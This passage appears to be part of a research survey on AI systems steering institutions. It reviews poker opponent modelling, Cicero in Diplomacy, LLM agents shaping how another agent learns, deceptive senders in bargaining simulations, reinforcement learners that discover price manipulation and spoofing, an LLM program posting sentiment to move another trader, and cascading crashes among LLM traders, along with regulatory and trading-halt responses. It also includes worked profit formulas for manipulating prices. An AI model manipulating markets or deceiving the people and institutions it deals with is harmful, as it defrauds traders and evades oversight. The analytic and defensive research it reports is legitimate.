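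Nearly two thirds of that gain came from one opponent, an extreme over-raiser against which StratFormer gained 0.821. Against an opponent that called slightly too often, StratFormer did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium strategy, apparently because it bluffed too much against a player who rarely folded. Against equilibrium play it did 0.050 worse. Caen and colleagues conclude that the program must also learn to turn its opponent model into a good strategy, since an accurate model alone is not enough. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports a more even result for another learned program, which beat its baseline against every test opponent in two small poker games and nearly matched equilibrium play when facing it.

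A program can also wait for strong evidence before exploiting an opponent's habit. The program in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) treats a habit as real only when the data show that its frequency clearly differs from the equilibrium frequency. It then computes a restricted response, calculates the most that response could lose, and plays it only if that amount is within a set limit of 0.15 chips a hand.

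Against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, the program was earning 0.209 chips a hand by the end of 800 hands. That was 6.2 times as much as an all-or-nothing rule that switched to a full best response only once it had proof of a profit, but less than a fifth of the 1.169 chips a hand that a player with perfect knowledge of each opponent's strategy would have earned. Using the same model to mix a best response with equilibrium play earned slightly more, 0.227 chips a hand, but exposed the player to losses of up to 2.04 chips a hand.

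Li and Huang also tried an opponent that showed a weakness as bait and then played perfectly against whatever the program did next. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

This safety requires a lot of evidence. If an opponent takes some action 28 percent of the time instead of the equilibrium's 10 percent, Li and Huang's test needs about a thousand observations to confirm the difference. The program played twelve opponents whose errors were spread thinly over many situations. It found something it could safely exploit in one of them after 800 hands, in five after 2,400 and in seven after 5,000. A committee that decides one relevant case a month would take more than eighty years to produce a thousand observations.

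A system trying to steer an institution could need fewer observations if it accepted more false leads or started from a better guess. The count can start with imaginary observations based on records of other players. Similarly, an LLM that has read the minutes of many committees may start with a reasonable idea of how a new one will behave. The accuracy of such guesses would have to be tested separately, because it can't be inferred from card games.

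In large games, a program can search only a limited number of moves ahead and usually assumes perfect play after that. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, kept using a model of the opponent past that point. In poker and battleship, this more than doubled the gain against opponents who made their mistakes late in the game.

### Cicero

Like institutions, players of the board game Diplomacy respond to what others say as well as what they do. Seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private before each turn, then all move at once, and their promises are not binding. In 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* introduced Cicero, a program from a team at Meta that combined a language model with a planning algorithm.

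Cicero predicted each player's move from the board and the conversation so far. It then adjusted these predictions by assuming that people partly follow habit and partly pursue their interests, and chose its own move in response. The language model wrote messages guided by this planned move and by a move that Cicero sought from the other player. Before sending a message, Cicero could also estimate how it would change the other players' moves and Cicero's own prospects. This estimate is an interventional prediction, with the message as the input. Cicero could use it to discard messages that would hurt its position, for example by giving away an attack.

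In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, Cicero averaged 25.8 percent of the available points, while its opponents averaged 12.4 percent. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game.

The score does not show how much of this success came from steering people with messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues studied this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), using two dozen further games between Cicero and human players. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but was weak at persuasion and deception, and concluded that it won mainly through strategy. The language models of 2026 are far more capable than Cicero's, so its weakness at persuasion is weak evidence of how well they persuade.

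### Shaping how an opponent learns

Cicero tried to influence players' next moves, whereas in opponent shaping, an agent tries to influence what another agent learns, so that the other agent's habits change in the shaper's favour. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested this with two copies of a small LLM playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns nothing.

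One copy was an ordinary learner. After each game of 20 rounds, it adjusted itself to earn more in the next one, treating the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings. The other copy, the shaper, received a running tally of past outcomes and adjusted itself only after five games, using its total score. Its training could therefore reward moves that lost points early but led the learner to act in ways that helped the shaper.

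When two ordinary learners played each other, both ended up defecting and earned 1.00 a round. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 a round and the learner 0.10, even though the learner could have secured 1 by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it again gradually. Giving an ordinary learner extra information about past rounds did not produce this result.

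The same method can help both sides. In the stag hunt, a game in which two players do best if they trust each other to hunt the larger animal, pairs of ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points each, while players in pairs that included a shaper each earned 3.96.

Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model and games with two possible moves, without communication between players. The learner was also easy to influence because it did not account for the possibility that its partner might be influencing it. Still, some institutions learn similarly. A regulator that revises its rules each year to fit last year's filings, without asking why firms filed as they did, gives those firms a chance to shape the rules.

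### When one side models more deeply

The learner in these experiments had no model of the shaper. Having one helps only up to a point, as Leonenko's degrees of reflex suggest, because a player who models others to a fixed depth can be manipulated by someone who models one level deeper. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with simulations of a bargaining game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

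The receiver believes that the sender either makes offers at random or is a simple bargainer who starts low and raises the offer after a refusal. The receiver benefits from refusing a bargainer's low offers, but it should accept any offer from a random sender because refusing achieves nothing.

A deeper sender can simulate this reasoning. It opens with a generous offer, which a bargainer would almost never make, and the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver still believes they are random because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. The sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's preferences.

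The receiver could add this kind of deceiver to its list of possible senders, but a sender who modelled the longer list could then deceive it in another way. Alon and colleagues propose a defence that does not require the receiver to understand the trick. The receiver checks whether the pattern of offers looks typical of any type of sender it knows, and whether its own earnings are about what it expected. If no known type passes both checks, the receiver refuses every later offer. A deeper sender can foresee this refusal and will make better offers to avoid it. In one setting, the defence cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent.

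The defence has drawbacks. A receiver with strict checks often mistook a truly random sender for a deceiver and gave up money. Some settings cut the receiver's earnings against a deceiver by more than half. The best settings against one type of sender were not the best against another. The deceiver also learned to vary its offers to stay just within the limits.

Institutions already defend themselves by acting on suspicious patterns. For example, a purchasing office can suspend a contract because the bids look oddly regular, without knowing how the bidders are colluding. This makes institutions harder to steer than a test against a fixed opponent would suggest, but they will also sometimes punish honest applicants who look unusual.

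### Models of human attackers

Researchers have compared opponent models with more cautious planning in security games in which people play the attackers. A defender with too few guards to cover every target decides how often to protect each one, and an attacker who knows these frequencies chooses a target. A common model of the attacker is quantal response, in which people make mistakes but make serious ones less often. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) analyses the usual version, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the option's value to the attacker and λ measures how rational the attacker is. If λ is 1 and two targets are worth 2 and 1, the attacker picks the better one about 73 percent of the time, and this approaches 100 percent as λ grows.

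A defender can instead limit the damage without predicting what the attacker will do. How cautious the defender is makes a large difference when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. In a three-target example from *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022), a defender facing a rational attacker guards the second target 47 percent of the time, while one who assumes the attacker will do whatever harms the defender most guards it about 1 percent of the time.

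In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang, Azaria and colleagues (2013) compared the two approaches using 11,102 games played by 547 people. An earlier study had favoured a robust method, which limits the defender's loss when attackers make mistakes but does not predict those mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues built a better model of attackers' behaviour, which learned how much weight people put on a target's reward, its penalty and the chance of getting caught. Defences based on this model did significantly better than the robust method. The model's advantage was smaller against security intelligence experts, who played more rationally than members of the public.

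Most of this evidence concerns people who had little chance to adapt. In repeated games, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) found that attackers changed their choices after successes and failures, a pattern earlier models had ignored. Their paper, *A Game of Thrones*, also reports that collecting more early-round data did not solve the problem, because attackers had met too few kinds of situation for anyone to learn a reliable model. The poker researchers had the same difficulty with self-play.

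### Predicting poachers

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) applies this research to poaching in national parks. It uses patrol records to predict where poachers will set snares, and suggests patrol routes. The records are incomplete, since rangers find snares only where they look. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2020) describes field tests in Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park and Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary. Rangers patrolled areas that PAWS had rated as high, medium or low risk, without knowing the ratings, and found more signs of poaching in the areas rated as riskier.

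The tests are good evidence that PAWS ranked areas correctly in a real contest with people trying to avoid detection, but weaker evidence of a steering gain. Measuring that gain would require comparing patrols guided by PAWS with patrols planned by experienced rangers, and counting the animals saved as well as the snares found. The tests also do not show how poachers respond once they notice the new patrols. They might give up, or move to areas that PAWS rates as safe, where fewer rangers would be looking.

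### Randomizing as a defence

A player can protect itself from an opponent model by acting at random. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows that each throw has a probability of one third can't use that knowledge to win. When some targets matter more than others, the right probabilities are unequal. Suppose one guard must cover two gates, and a successful attack does 3 units of damage at the first and 1 at the second. If the guard covers the first gate three quarters of the time, an attack on either gate does an expected 0.75 units of damage. If the guard instead alternated between the gates each day, an observant attacker could strike the first gate on a day it was unguarded and do 3 units of damage. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomize checkpoints and dog patrols in a similar way.

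An institution can randomize which files it audits, when it inspects and who hears a case. It has less freedom to randomize the decisions themselves, because courts and regulators must give reasons and treat similar cases alike. Random assignment also does not protect against a tactic that works on everyone. If requests that stress safety impress every member of a committee, they will work whoever reads the file. Random assignment even helps outsiders study the members, because differences in their decisions then do not come from differences in their cases.

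A player who randomizes gives up some chances to use what they know about an opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium mix only breaks even on average against someone who plays too much rock, and a guard who follows a random schedule will sometimes ignore a good tip about where the next attack will be.

### What games lack

Li and Huang's program can cap its losses because it can check every move that either player could make. No one can check every move an institution could make. A committee that becomes suspicious may send the file to a lawyer, rewrite the application form or ban the applicant, and the steerer's model may include none of these responses.

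The steerer may also be wrong about what the institution wants. Ganzfried points out that an opponent who seems irrational may value the outcomes differently. An equilibrium strategy's guarantee holds only in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. But an applicant and a committee may both want a safe project, and several other parties may have a say. In such games an equilibrium strategy can do very badly if the other players don't play their equilibrium strategies, so a steerer who distrusts the model has no equally safe strategy to fall back on.

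Most institutions also offer far fewer chances to learn. A company may face a particular merger review only once, and a general may fight a particular enemy only once. Researchers can rerun a crisis game as often as they like with language models playing the leaders, but the results describe how the models behave rather than how real leaders would. Financial markets are more like games because exchanges publish their rules, profit is easy to count, and a program can place thousands of orders a day and see how other traders respond.

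## Trading programs that learn to move prices in simulated markets

Buying shares pushes the price up a little, and selling them pushes it down. Because of this effect, called price impact, a market's response to an input is easier to measure than any other institution's. The input is an order of known size, and the exchange records the resulting price within moments. Prices also move for other reasons, but those movements average out over many orders.

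Part of a trade's impact on the price is temporary. A buyer in a hurry has to accept worse offers and so pays more for that order, but later prices stay the same. The rest is permanent, for example because other traders take the purchase as a sign of good news.

Under the square-root law of price impact, an order four times as large moves the price only about twice as far. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) ranks this among the most robust regularities found in markets in the past 30 years, and *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) found it in a survey of the whole Tokyo Stock Exchange. Unlike someone trying to steer a committee, someone trying to steer a market therefore has a rough formula for its response before placing an order.

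### Profiting from one's own price impact

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo use a simple model to study whether a program can learn to make money purely by moving the price. In the model, buying v shares permanently raises the price by θv^δ and temporarily adds κv to the price paid for each share. Selling does the reverse. The parameters θ and κ set the strength of the two effects, and because δ is below 1, doubling an order less than doubles its permanent impact. Random noise also moves the price at each step.

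Suppose a trader buys a shares, buys a more, and then sells all 2a. The first purchase raises the price by θa^δ, so the second costs θa^(1+δ) more than it would have at the starting price. By the time of the sale, the price is 2θa^δ above the start, so selling 2a shares brings in an extra 4θa^(1+δ). That leaves a gain of 3θa^(1+δ). The temporary cost is κ times the square of each order, or κ(a² + a² + 4a²). The expected profit is therefore:

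3θa^(1+δ) − 6κa²

The table uses the paper's values, θ = 0.0001, κ = 0.0003 and δ = 0.1. Order sizes are in the model's own units, and amounts of money are in millionths.

| Size of each purchase (a) | Gain from moving the price | Temporary cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 23.8 | 18.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.2 | 51.1 | 72.0 | −20.9 |
| 1 | 300 | 1,800 | −1,500 |

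Small trades make money even though nothing about the company has changed. Halving the orders reduces the temporary cost to a quarter but the gain only to slightly less than half, so the gain exceeds the cost below a size of about 0.14. If permanent impact were proportional to size (δ = 1), the same three trades would lose money at every size.

Round trips probably earn less in real markets. With δ at one half, as in the square-root law, the best three-step round trip earns about a fiftieth of what it earns at 0.1. The comparison is rough, because the law describes large orders that traders split into pieces. *The "double" square-root law* also reports that the impact of each piece fades with time, whereas this model includes permanent impact.

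### A learner against a planner

Tsaknaki and her co-authors then gave two programs 21 steps in which to trade and end with no shares. One used reinforcement learning, or trial and error to earn a reward. It received the time, its holdings and the current price, but no equations, and practised for 500 rounds. The other, a planner, had the correct equations but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from 500 simulated orders before computing its best plan. The researchers also tried the planner with 5,000 orders. The table gives average profits in later test rounds, in ten-thousandths.

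| Volatility | Learner, 500 rounds | Planner, 500 orders | Planner, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.002) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |
| Middle (0.003) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| High (0.0168) | 11 (not significant) | −5,942 | −4,082 |

With equal data, the learner won at low and middle volatility. The planner won only at low volatility and with ten times the data. At high volatility no program made a statistically significant profit, not even one that had the true parameters.

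The planner failed because it used inaccurate parameter estimates. At middle volatility, the average estimate of δ from 500 orders was 0.79, while the true value was 0.1. The planner then searched for the best plan under the wrong parameters, so it chose plans that looked good because of the errors.

A program may therefore be able to steer an institution without an explicit model of it. The learner learned to predict the total reward that would follow from each possible trade, but it had no separate description of how prices respond, so someone who inspected such a program for a model of the market might not find one.

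The results also suggest that noise can protect a market. Tsaknaki and colleagues based the high volatility on Microsoft's share price in 2018, which makes it the realistic setting. The middle level is less than a fifth as high. But because the noise averages to zero, it only makes good plans hard to recognize and doesn't reduce the expected profit of a fixed plan. If the learner's average profit at high volatility wasn't due to chance, it would take about 6,000 rounds to distinguish it from zero by two standard errors, which a fast trading firm might be able to run.

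The set-up helped the learner in two ways. The learner could practise manipulation for free, whereas in a live market each failed attempt would cost money and might alert other traders. The reward formula also credited it for buying, and the rules made it sell everything at the last step, so it unsurprisingly learned to buy for 20 steps and then sell. It mainly had to discover how much to trade. When the researchers reversed a sign in the formula, it learned to sell first.

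Other simulations did less to encourage manipulation. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes one in which a learner rewarded only for profit discovered spoofing, or placing and then cancelling orders to give a false impression of supply or demand. But when Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude models ordinary trading tasks in a simulated market in *TradeGauntlet*, the only alerts were for models trading against their own orders.

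### A cycle among herding traders

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) put a learning agent among 20,000 simulated small investors, rather than against a formula like the learner above. These investors tended to buy after the price had risen over the past five days. The agent's capital equalled a quarter of the value of all tradable shares. An evolutionary method tried many versions of a small neural network and kept the ones that earned the most.

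The agent settled into a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for 26 days, then spent 38 days buying and selling at the same time, which pushed the price up further. It sold its shares over the next 130 days and waited 28 days for the price to settle. No other trader in the market was learning. Over 2,000 trading days, or about eight years, the agent earned an average of 37.7 percent, which is only around 4 percent a year. Simple rules based on recent returns lost a little, and buying and holding lost 33.4 percent.

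Zhou and colleagues reduced the simulation to a few equations to find out what the cycle depends on. The cycle lasted only if price impact grew with the square root of order size and the agent's capital was at least about 1.3 percent of the value of tradable shares. It disappeared when impact was proportional to order size. In the full simulation, agents slightly below the capital threshold still made money, but without a lasting cycle.

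When the researchers removed herding from the equations, the price still swung by 2.17 percent, compared with 2.27 percent before. The agent can therefore keep the price cycling without herding, but this does not show that it can profit, because somebody still has to buy its shares at the high price. The simulated investors also keep the same rule however often they buy near the top, which is the kind of assumption open to the Lucas critique.

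### Posts that move other traders

A trading program can also influence what other traders believe. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) let a learning program choose how many shares to trade and what mood to express, from extremely negative to extremely positive. An LLM turned the mood into a social media post about the stock. A second trader sampled the posts about once a minute and traded in the direction of the prevailing sentiment. Byrd rewarded the first program only for increasing the value of its portfolio and gave it no information about what the mood setting did.

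Byrd ran both traders in a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders for nine securities. Allowing the program to post raised its average profit by 50 percent, from about $533 to $803 a session, and the second trader's average loss by 14 percent. The program seems to have learned to choose moods that led the second trader to move prices in the program's favour.

The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The second trader lost only about $2.50 more per session, so nearly all of the program's extra $270 must have come from the replayed orders. The people who placed those orders could not respond. Profits also varied by roughly $2,000 between trials for most of the securities. If the 180 trials with posts and the 180 without were independent, the $270 difference is about 1.4 standard errors and could be due to chance.

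Byrd also measured these profits on the program's training data. In a separate test without posts, the program's average profit fell from more than $500 on the training period to about $20 on a shorter period later the same day. The second trader never learned to distrust the posts. Byrd proposes replacing it with a trader that learns, to find out how much manipulation makes traders start to ignore the feed.

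### Crashes among LLM traders

LLM traders can be very predictable. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, asked three models what they would do with 300 shares after an unsourced headline reported that regulators were investigating the company. Two always sold and the third sold in 77 percent of cases, almost always the whole position.

They then simulated an hour of trading in a thin market, where traders followed these measured responses and made a decision every four minutes. With 100 traders based on the DeepSeek model, the false headline caused a fall of at least 5 percent in 2 percent of runs. The share of runs with such a fall rose to 92 percent with 200 traders and 100 percent with 300.

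The responses that Wang and Saxena had measured, using 324 questions per model, also predicted what happened when an LLM made the decisions live. With 200 traders, the live market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same number as when the simulation used the measured responses. Anyone can question a public LLM in private, whereas outsiders cannot question a copy of a committee that way. A market of traders built on such models may therefore be easier to steer than a market of people. It may also be harder to police because, as *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) points out, traders who react to a false post place genuine orders.

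Earlier exposure to a hoax gave one model, Gemini, some protection against it. When the researchers replayed a false tweet that hackers had sent from the Associated Press's account in 2013, Gemini usually identified the tweet as a hoax and sold in only 28 percent of cases. It sold in 96 percent of cases when they replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President".

### What trading halts can stop

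US exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its average over the previous five minutes. This pause never started in 300 simulated runs with the false headline. The selling was spread over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

Two controls that did not rely on the LLM did much better. One froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. With 400 traders, it reduced the average deepest fall from about 9.6 percent to 1.1 percent. The other barred any trader from trading once it had lost 3 percent, which prevented the LLM traders from deepening a crash that began elsewhere. Without this control, 400 DeepSeek traders turned a 9.2 percent fall into a 17.3 percent fall.

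When Wang and Saxena tested a control that made each trader sell its shares at a 3 percent loss instead of stopping, the sales triggered further sales, and in 400 of 450 runs the price fell by more than half. The freeze has a drawback too, because it halted one group of traders an average of 2.4 times per hour in calm markets.

Much of the danger came from traders acting at nearly the same time. When each trader kept its own schedule, with one to ten minutes between decisions, the headline crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs with 400 traders, but in 97 percent of runs with 600.

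### Rivals who push the price back

The other traders do not learn from being manipulated in any of these simulations. In a real market, a trader who thinks somebody has pushed a price too high can profit by selling, which pushes the price back down.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. They chose at random whether to push each market's price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 or leave it alone. Other traders undid part of each push, mostly within the first week, but some of the effect remained after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to move, as were those whose question also appeared on another site.

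This is better evidence about real traders than any of the simulations, because random choice separates the effect of the pushes from everything else that moved the prices. But Manifold had only around 10,000 active users, and in the main experiment they could only donate their winnings to charity. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their pushes lasted because they were small enough to leave the price looking plausible. In Colin Camerer's earlier experiment with bets on horse races, the effect vanished within about 20 minutes. A lasting change in price would help someone who wants the public to think a candidate is likely to win, but a trader who wants to make money from it still has to sell without pushing the price back down.

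### Programs that nobody told to manipulate

Market-abuse law can punish manipulation, but some of its rules depend on intent. Byrd notes that the US banned spoofing in 2010 and describes it as placing orders "with the intent to cancel before execution". If a program learned for itself that such orders are profitable, there is no instruction to show what anyone intended. A case might then depend on what the program's owner knew or what the owner rewarded it for.

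European supervisors focus on the firm. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, holds firms fully accountable for what their systems do and adds that using self-learning models "does not dilute this responsibility". On that view, a firm cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody told the program to manipulate the market. AFM's worst-case scenario involves programs that learn which sequences of trades move prices profitably and which behaviour sets off alerts.

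In February 2026 the EU's markets authority, ESMA, published guidance that requires firms to test in advance whether their algorithms could contribute to disorderly or abusive trading, and to test again after every material change, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The retesting requirement is harder to apply to a program that keeps learning while it trades, because its behaviour can change without anyone modifying it. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* argues that self-learning, opaque programs also make it harder to decide who is liable, and that the EU's market-abuse rules may not deter manipulation.

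In some cases there may be no manipulator. In *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025) model a market maker that sets how strongly prices react to trades and a trader that chooses how much to buy or sell. Both own shares, so a higher price makes both richer on paper. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, learning programs in these two roles push the price increasingly far above its fundamental value without communicating.

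Limits on orders apply whatever the intent behind a trade. US rules require brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Wang and Saxena inspected the code of seven published LLM trading systems, all research prototypes, and found that none enforced a position limit or a stop-loss outside the LLM.

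## Artificial societies whose true rules are known

Anyone who steers a real society takes one action and sees one result, so they cannot observe what a different action would have done. A city that closes its schools during an epidemic, for example, cannot count how many people would have fallen ill with the schools open. Rasooly and Rozzi avoided this problem by pushing prices up or down at random in hundreds of prediction markets, but no government has hundreds of similar countries to experiment on.

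In a simulated society, programmers can go back to the same starting point, apply a different policy and compare the results. They also know the rules that produced the data, so they can tell a correct explanation from a wrong one that happens to fit. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used simulated societies to test social scientists' methods in its Ground Truth program.

### Four hidden worlds

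*The Ground Truth program* (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that separated the people who knew the rules from those who had to discover them. Four teams each programmed a simulated society. Two research teams, led by the University of Chicago and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, studied all four societies. They requested data much as social scientists would, for example by proposing a survey or an experiment. An evaluation team passed messages between the two sides and removed anything that would reveal the rules.

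*Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) gives the Chicago team's account. The first of the four simulated worlds was a city whose residents worked, ate out, made friends and could catch diseases. In the second, groups competed for income and took part in regional elections. The third simulated people's reactions to hurricanes, and the fourth was a country with an insurgency and food shortages.

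The researchers took three tests in each of three challenges. In the explain test, they drew a diagram of the society's variables, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and the evaluators compared it with the true diagram. In the predict test, they answered questions about the future, including what would happen under changed conditions. The prescribe test measured steering directly, because the researchers chose actions to reach a goal, such as fewer casualties, and the programmers carried out those actions in the simulation.

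DARPA had planned to make the societies more complex with each challenge. The first proved so hard that the organisers kept complexity about the same in the second and let the researchers collect more data. In the third, they raised the complexity but also gave the teams all the observable data for the predict and prescribe tests.

### Choosing 200 people who will make friends

One prescription task in the second challenge was to choose 200 of the city's residents. The programmers would remove everyone else, run the city for 30 days and calculate the average number of friends each person had in the last week. They told the Chicago team that a random group had averaged 5.05 friends, and let the team test four groups before making its final choice.

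| How the team chose the 200 people | Average number of friends |
|---|---|
| At random (the programmers' example) | 5.05 |
| Trial 1: to reflect the city's mix of age, education and income | 6.15 |
| Trial 2: matched samples, to study location and other features | 5.87 |
| Trial 3: to study the effect of living near one another | 6.36 |
| Trial 4: from clusters of homes, favouring homes whose residents had many friends | 15.04 |
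| Final choice: an adjusted version of trial 4 | 14.10 |

Steering produced about 9 more friends per person than a random choice did. The team's last adjustments seem to have reduced that gain by nearly one friend per person.

The simulated residents went to places that suited them and befriended people they met there. The first two trials came from a team member trained in social theory, who had instead expected people to seek out friends like themselves. A colleague trained in mapping thought of grouping people by where they lived, which worked far better even though the team did not yet know the true rule. An entry in an online contest the team had run used a similar method, which made the team more confident in the idea.

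The team had advantages that someone steering a real institution would lack. It could try four interventions on the society itself without any trial affecting the next, whereas a committee would remember the first three. The task also had no opponent, so it did not test whether the gain would last once an opponent adapted.

### Steering without good predictions

Both teams got full marks for prescription in the city simulation in that challenge, but Chicago got only 35 percent of its predictions right and Johns Hopkins 4 percent. The table's figures come from Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues (2022), *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?*, and show the percentage of answers that fell within the acceptable range. The evaluators could not score prediction or prescription in the conflict simulation because of a fault in its results.

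| Society and challenge | Predict, Chicago | Predict, Johns Hopkins | Prescribe, Chicago | Prescribe, Johns Hopkins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, 1 | 17 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| City, 2 | 35 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| City, 3 | 32 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| Elections and income, 1 | 14 | 14 | 67 | 67 |
| Elections and income, 2 | 11 | 20 | 50 | 33 |
| Elections and income, 3 | 50 | 75 | 33 | 83 |
| Hurricane, 1 | 25 | 25 | 87 | 77 |
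| Hurricane, 2 | 13 | 13 | 40 | 40 |
| Hurricane, 3 | 44 | 31 | 83 | 66 |

Scores can't be compared across societies because the questions differed, but each row compares the two teams on the same society and challenge. The teams' scores differed on both tests in only three rows, and in two of those the team that predicted better also prescribed better. In every row for the city, the teams had different prediction scores but the same prescription score.

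The teams struggled to explain the societies. At least half of the variables in each team's diagrams were real, but the teams found only 6 to 62 percent of the variables that existed and at most 27 percent of the causal links. Naugle and colleagues found that explanation scores alone accounted for 1 percent of the variation in prediction scores and 9 percent of the variation in prescription scores. One possible reason is that the teams largely ignored their explanations in the other tests. Explanation scores and three other factors together accounted for 66 percent of the variation in prescription scores, but this is weak evidence because the analysts selected those four factors from 22 candidates to fit 18 scores.

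The program therefore supports the lesson of the committee example, that someone can choose a good action with a model that predicts badly. It provides weaker evidence about how much the modelling helped, because the evaluators compared prescriptions with doing nothing and with the best available result, but not with what a sensible person would have chosen without a model. In the city's third challenge, the Chicago team's predictive model gave disappointing results, and the team based its successful prescriptions on "little more than logic and basic estimates". However, the teams worked before LLM agents could do this kind of analysis, so a current system might do considerably better.

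### Large data without context

Naugle and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of data a research team collected and its scores, although the teams thought more data would help. A third research team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, applied its methods to the other teams' data and then to everything the simulations had produced in the first challenge. With the full data, its explanations of the hurricane and conflict worlds stayed as good or improved on every measure, but its explanation of the elections world got worse on every measure.

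Graziul and colleagues argue that large data sets mislead people who do not know what the entries mean. In the city's records, for example, a variable called "has Child" suggested that residents lived in families, but it meant only that a resident had higher expenses. The team also thought the data on restaurant visits were enough, so it never discovered that the simulation had a separate process for eating, which was crucial to how disease spread.

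The Chicago team misunderstood the conflict world more seriously. It assumed that the inhabitants had fixed goals and pursued them as well as they could, but their goals changed with their experiences. The team found no more than 13 percent of that world's variables in any challenge, while Johns Hopkins found between 25 and 47 percent. Graziul and colleagues think that interviews would have revealed the error, but the simulated inhabitants could not be interviewed. They conclude that researchers need this kind of inside knowledge before they start measuring. Without it, the team did not know which factors to vary in an experiment until the program was nearly over.

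Simple methods sometimes beat advanced ones. The team tried to predict the spread of disease with neural networks that represented each person's contacts. A standard epidemic model, which tracks only the total numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people, was more accurate. The team later learned that the programmers had used a similar model to create the simulated epidemic, so the result may not hold for real diseases. No single method worked everywhere, and Graziul and colleagues recommend having several small groups try competing approaches.

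### Changing the rules of a market of LLMs

The Ground Truth programmers wrote every rule that their simulated people followed. In many newer artificial societies, an LLM plays each person. The researcher still sets the rules of interaction, but nobody has written down how the agents decide.

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how much the rules of interaction matter. Four LLM buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four LLM sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best set of trades matches the three highest values with the three lowest costs, for a total gain of 120. Chupilkin kept the values, costs and basic instructions the same and changed only the trading rules.

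In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and a central rule matches buyers with sellers. In a continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time and either accept an existing offer or make their own. With posted prices, one side names prices and the other accepts or declines. In bilateral bargaining, random pairs each get one chance to agree. The table shows what percentage of the possible gain the traders achieved, for all four models together and for two of them.

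| Trading rules | All four models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

The rules also determined who benefited. Buyers received 84 percent of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14 percent when buyers posted them. Someone who controls an institution's procedures may therefore be able to steer it without persuading any of its members.

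But the best procedure depended on the model. A designer who tested bilateral bargaining and a continuous double auction on Gemini would choose bargaining, which achieved 81 percent of the possible gain, compared with 35 percent for the auction. If the actual traders were Claude agents, bargaining would achieve 33 percent, compared with 81 percent for the auction. Chupilkin did not run the experiment on people, so it does not show whether either model would be a good guide to a human market.

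### The right total from the wrong behaviour

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) repeats an earlier human experiment with LLM agents in place of the people and compares the results. In the original experiment, people in a large network repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and every other outcome earned nothing. The researchers tried nine models and did most of their analysis with a version of Llama 4, because its overall level of cooperation was closest to the human level.

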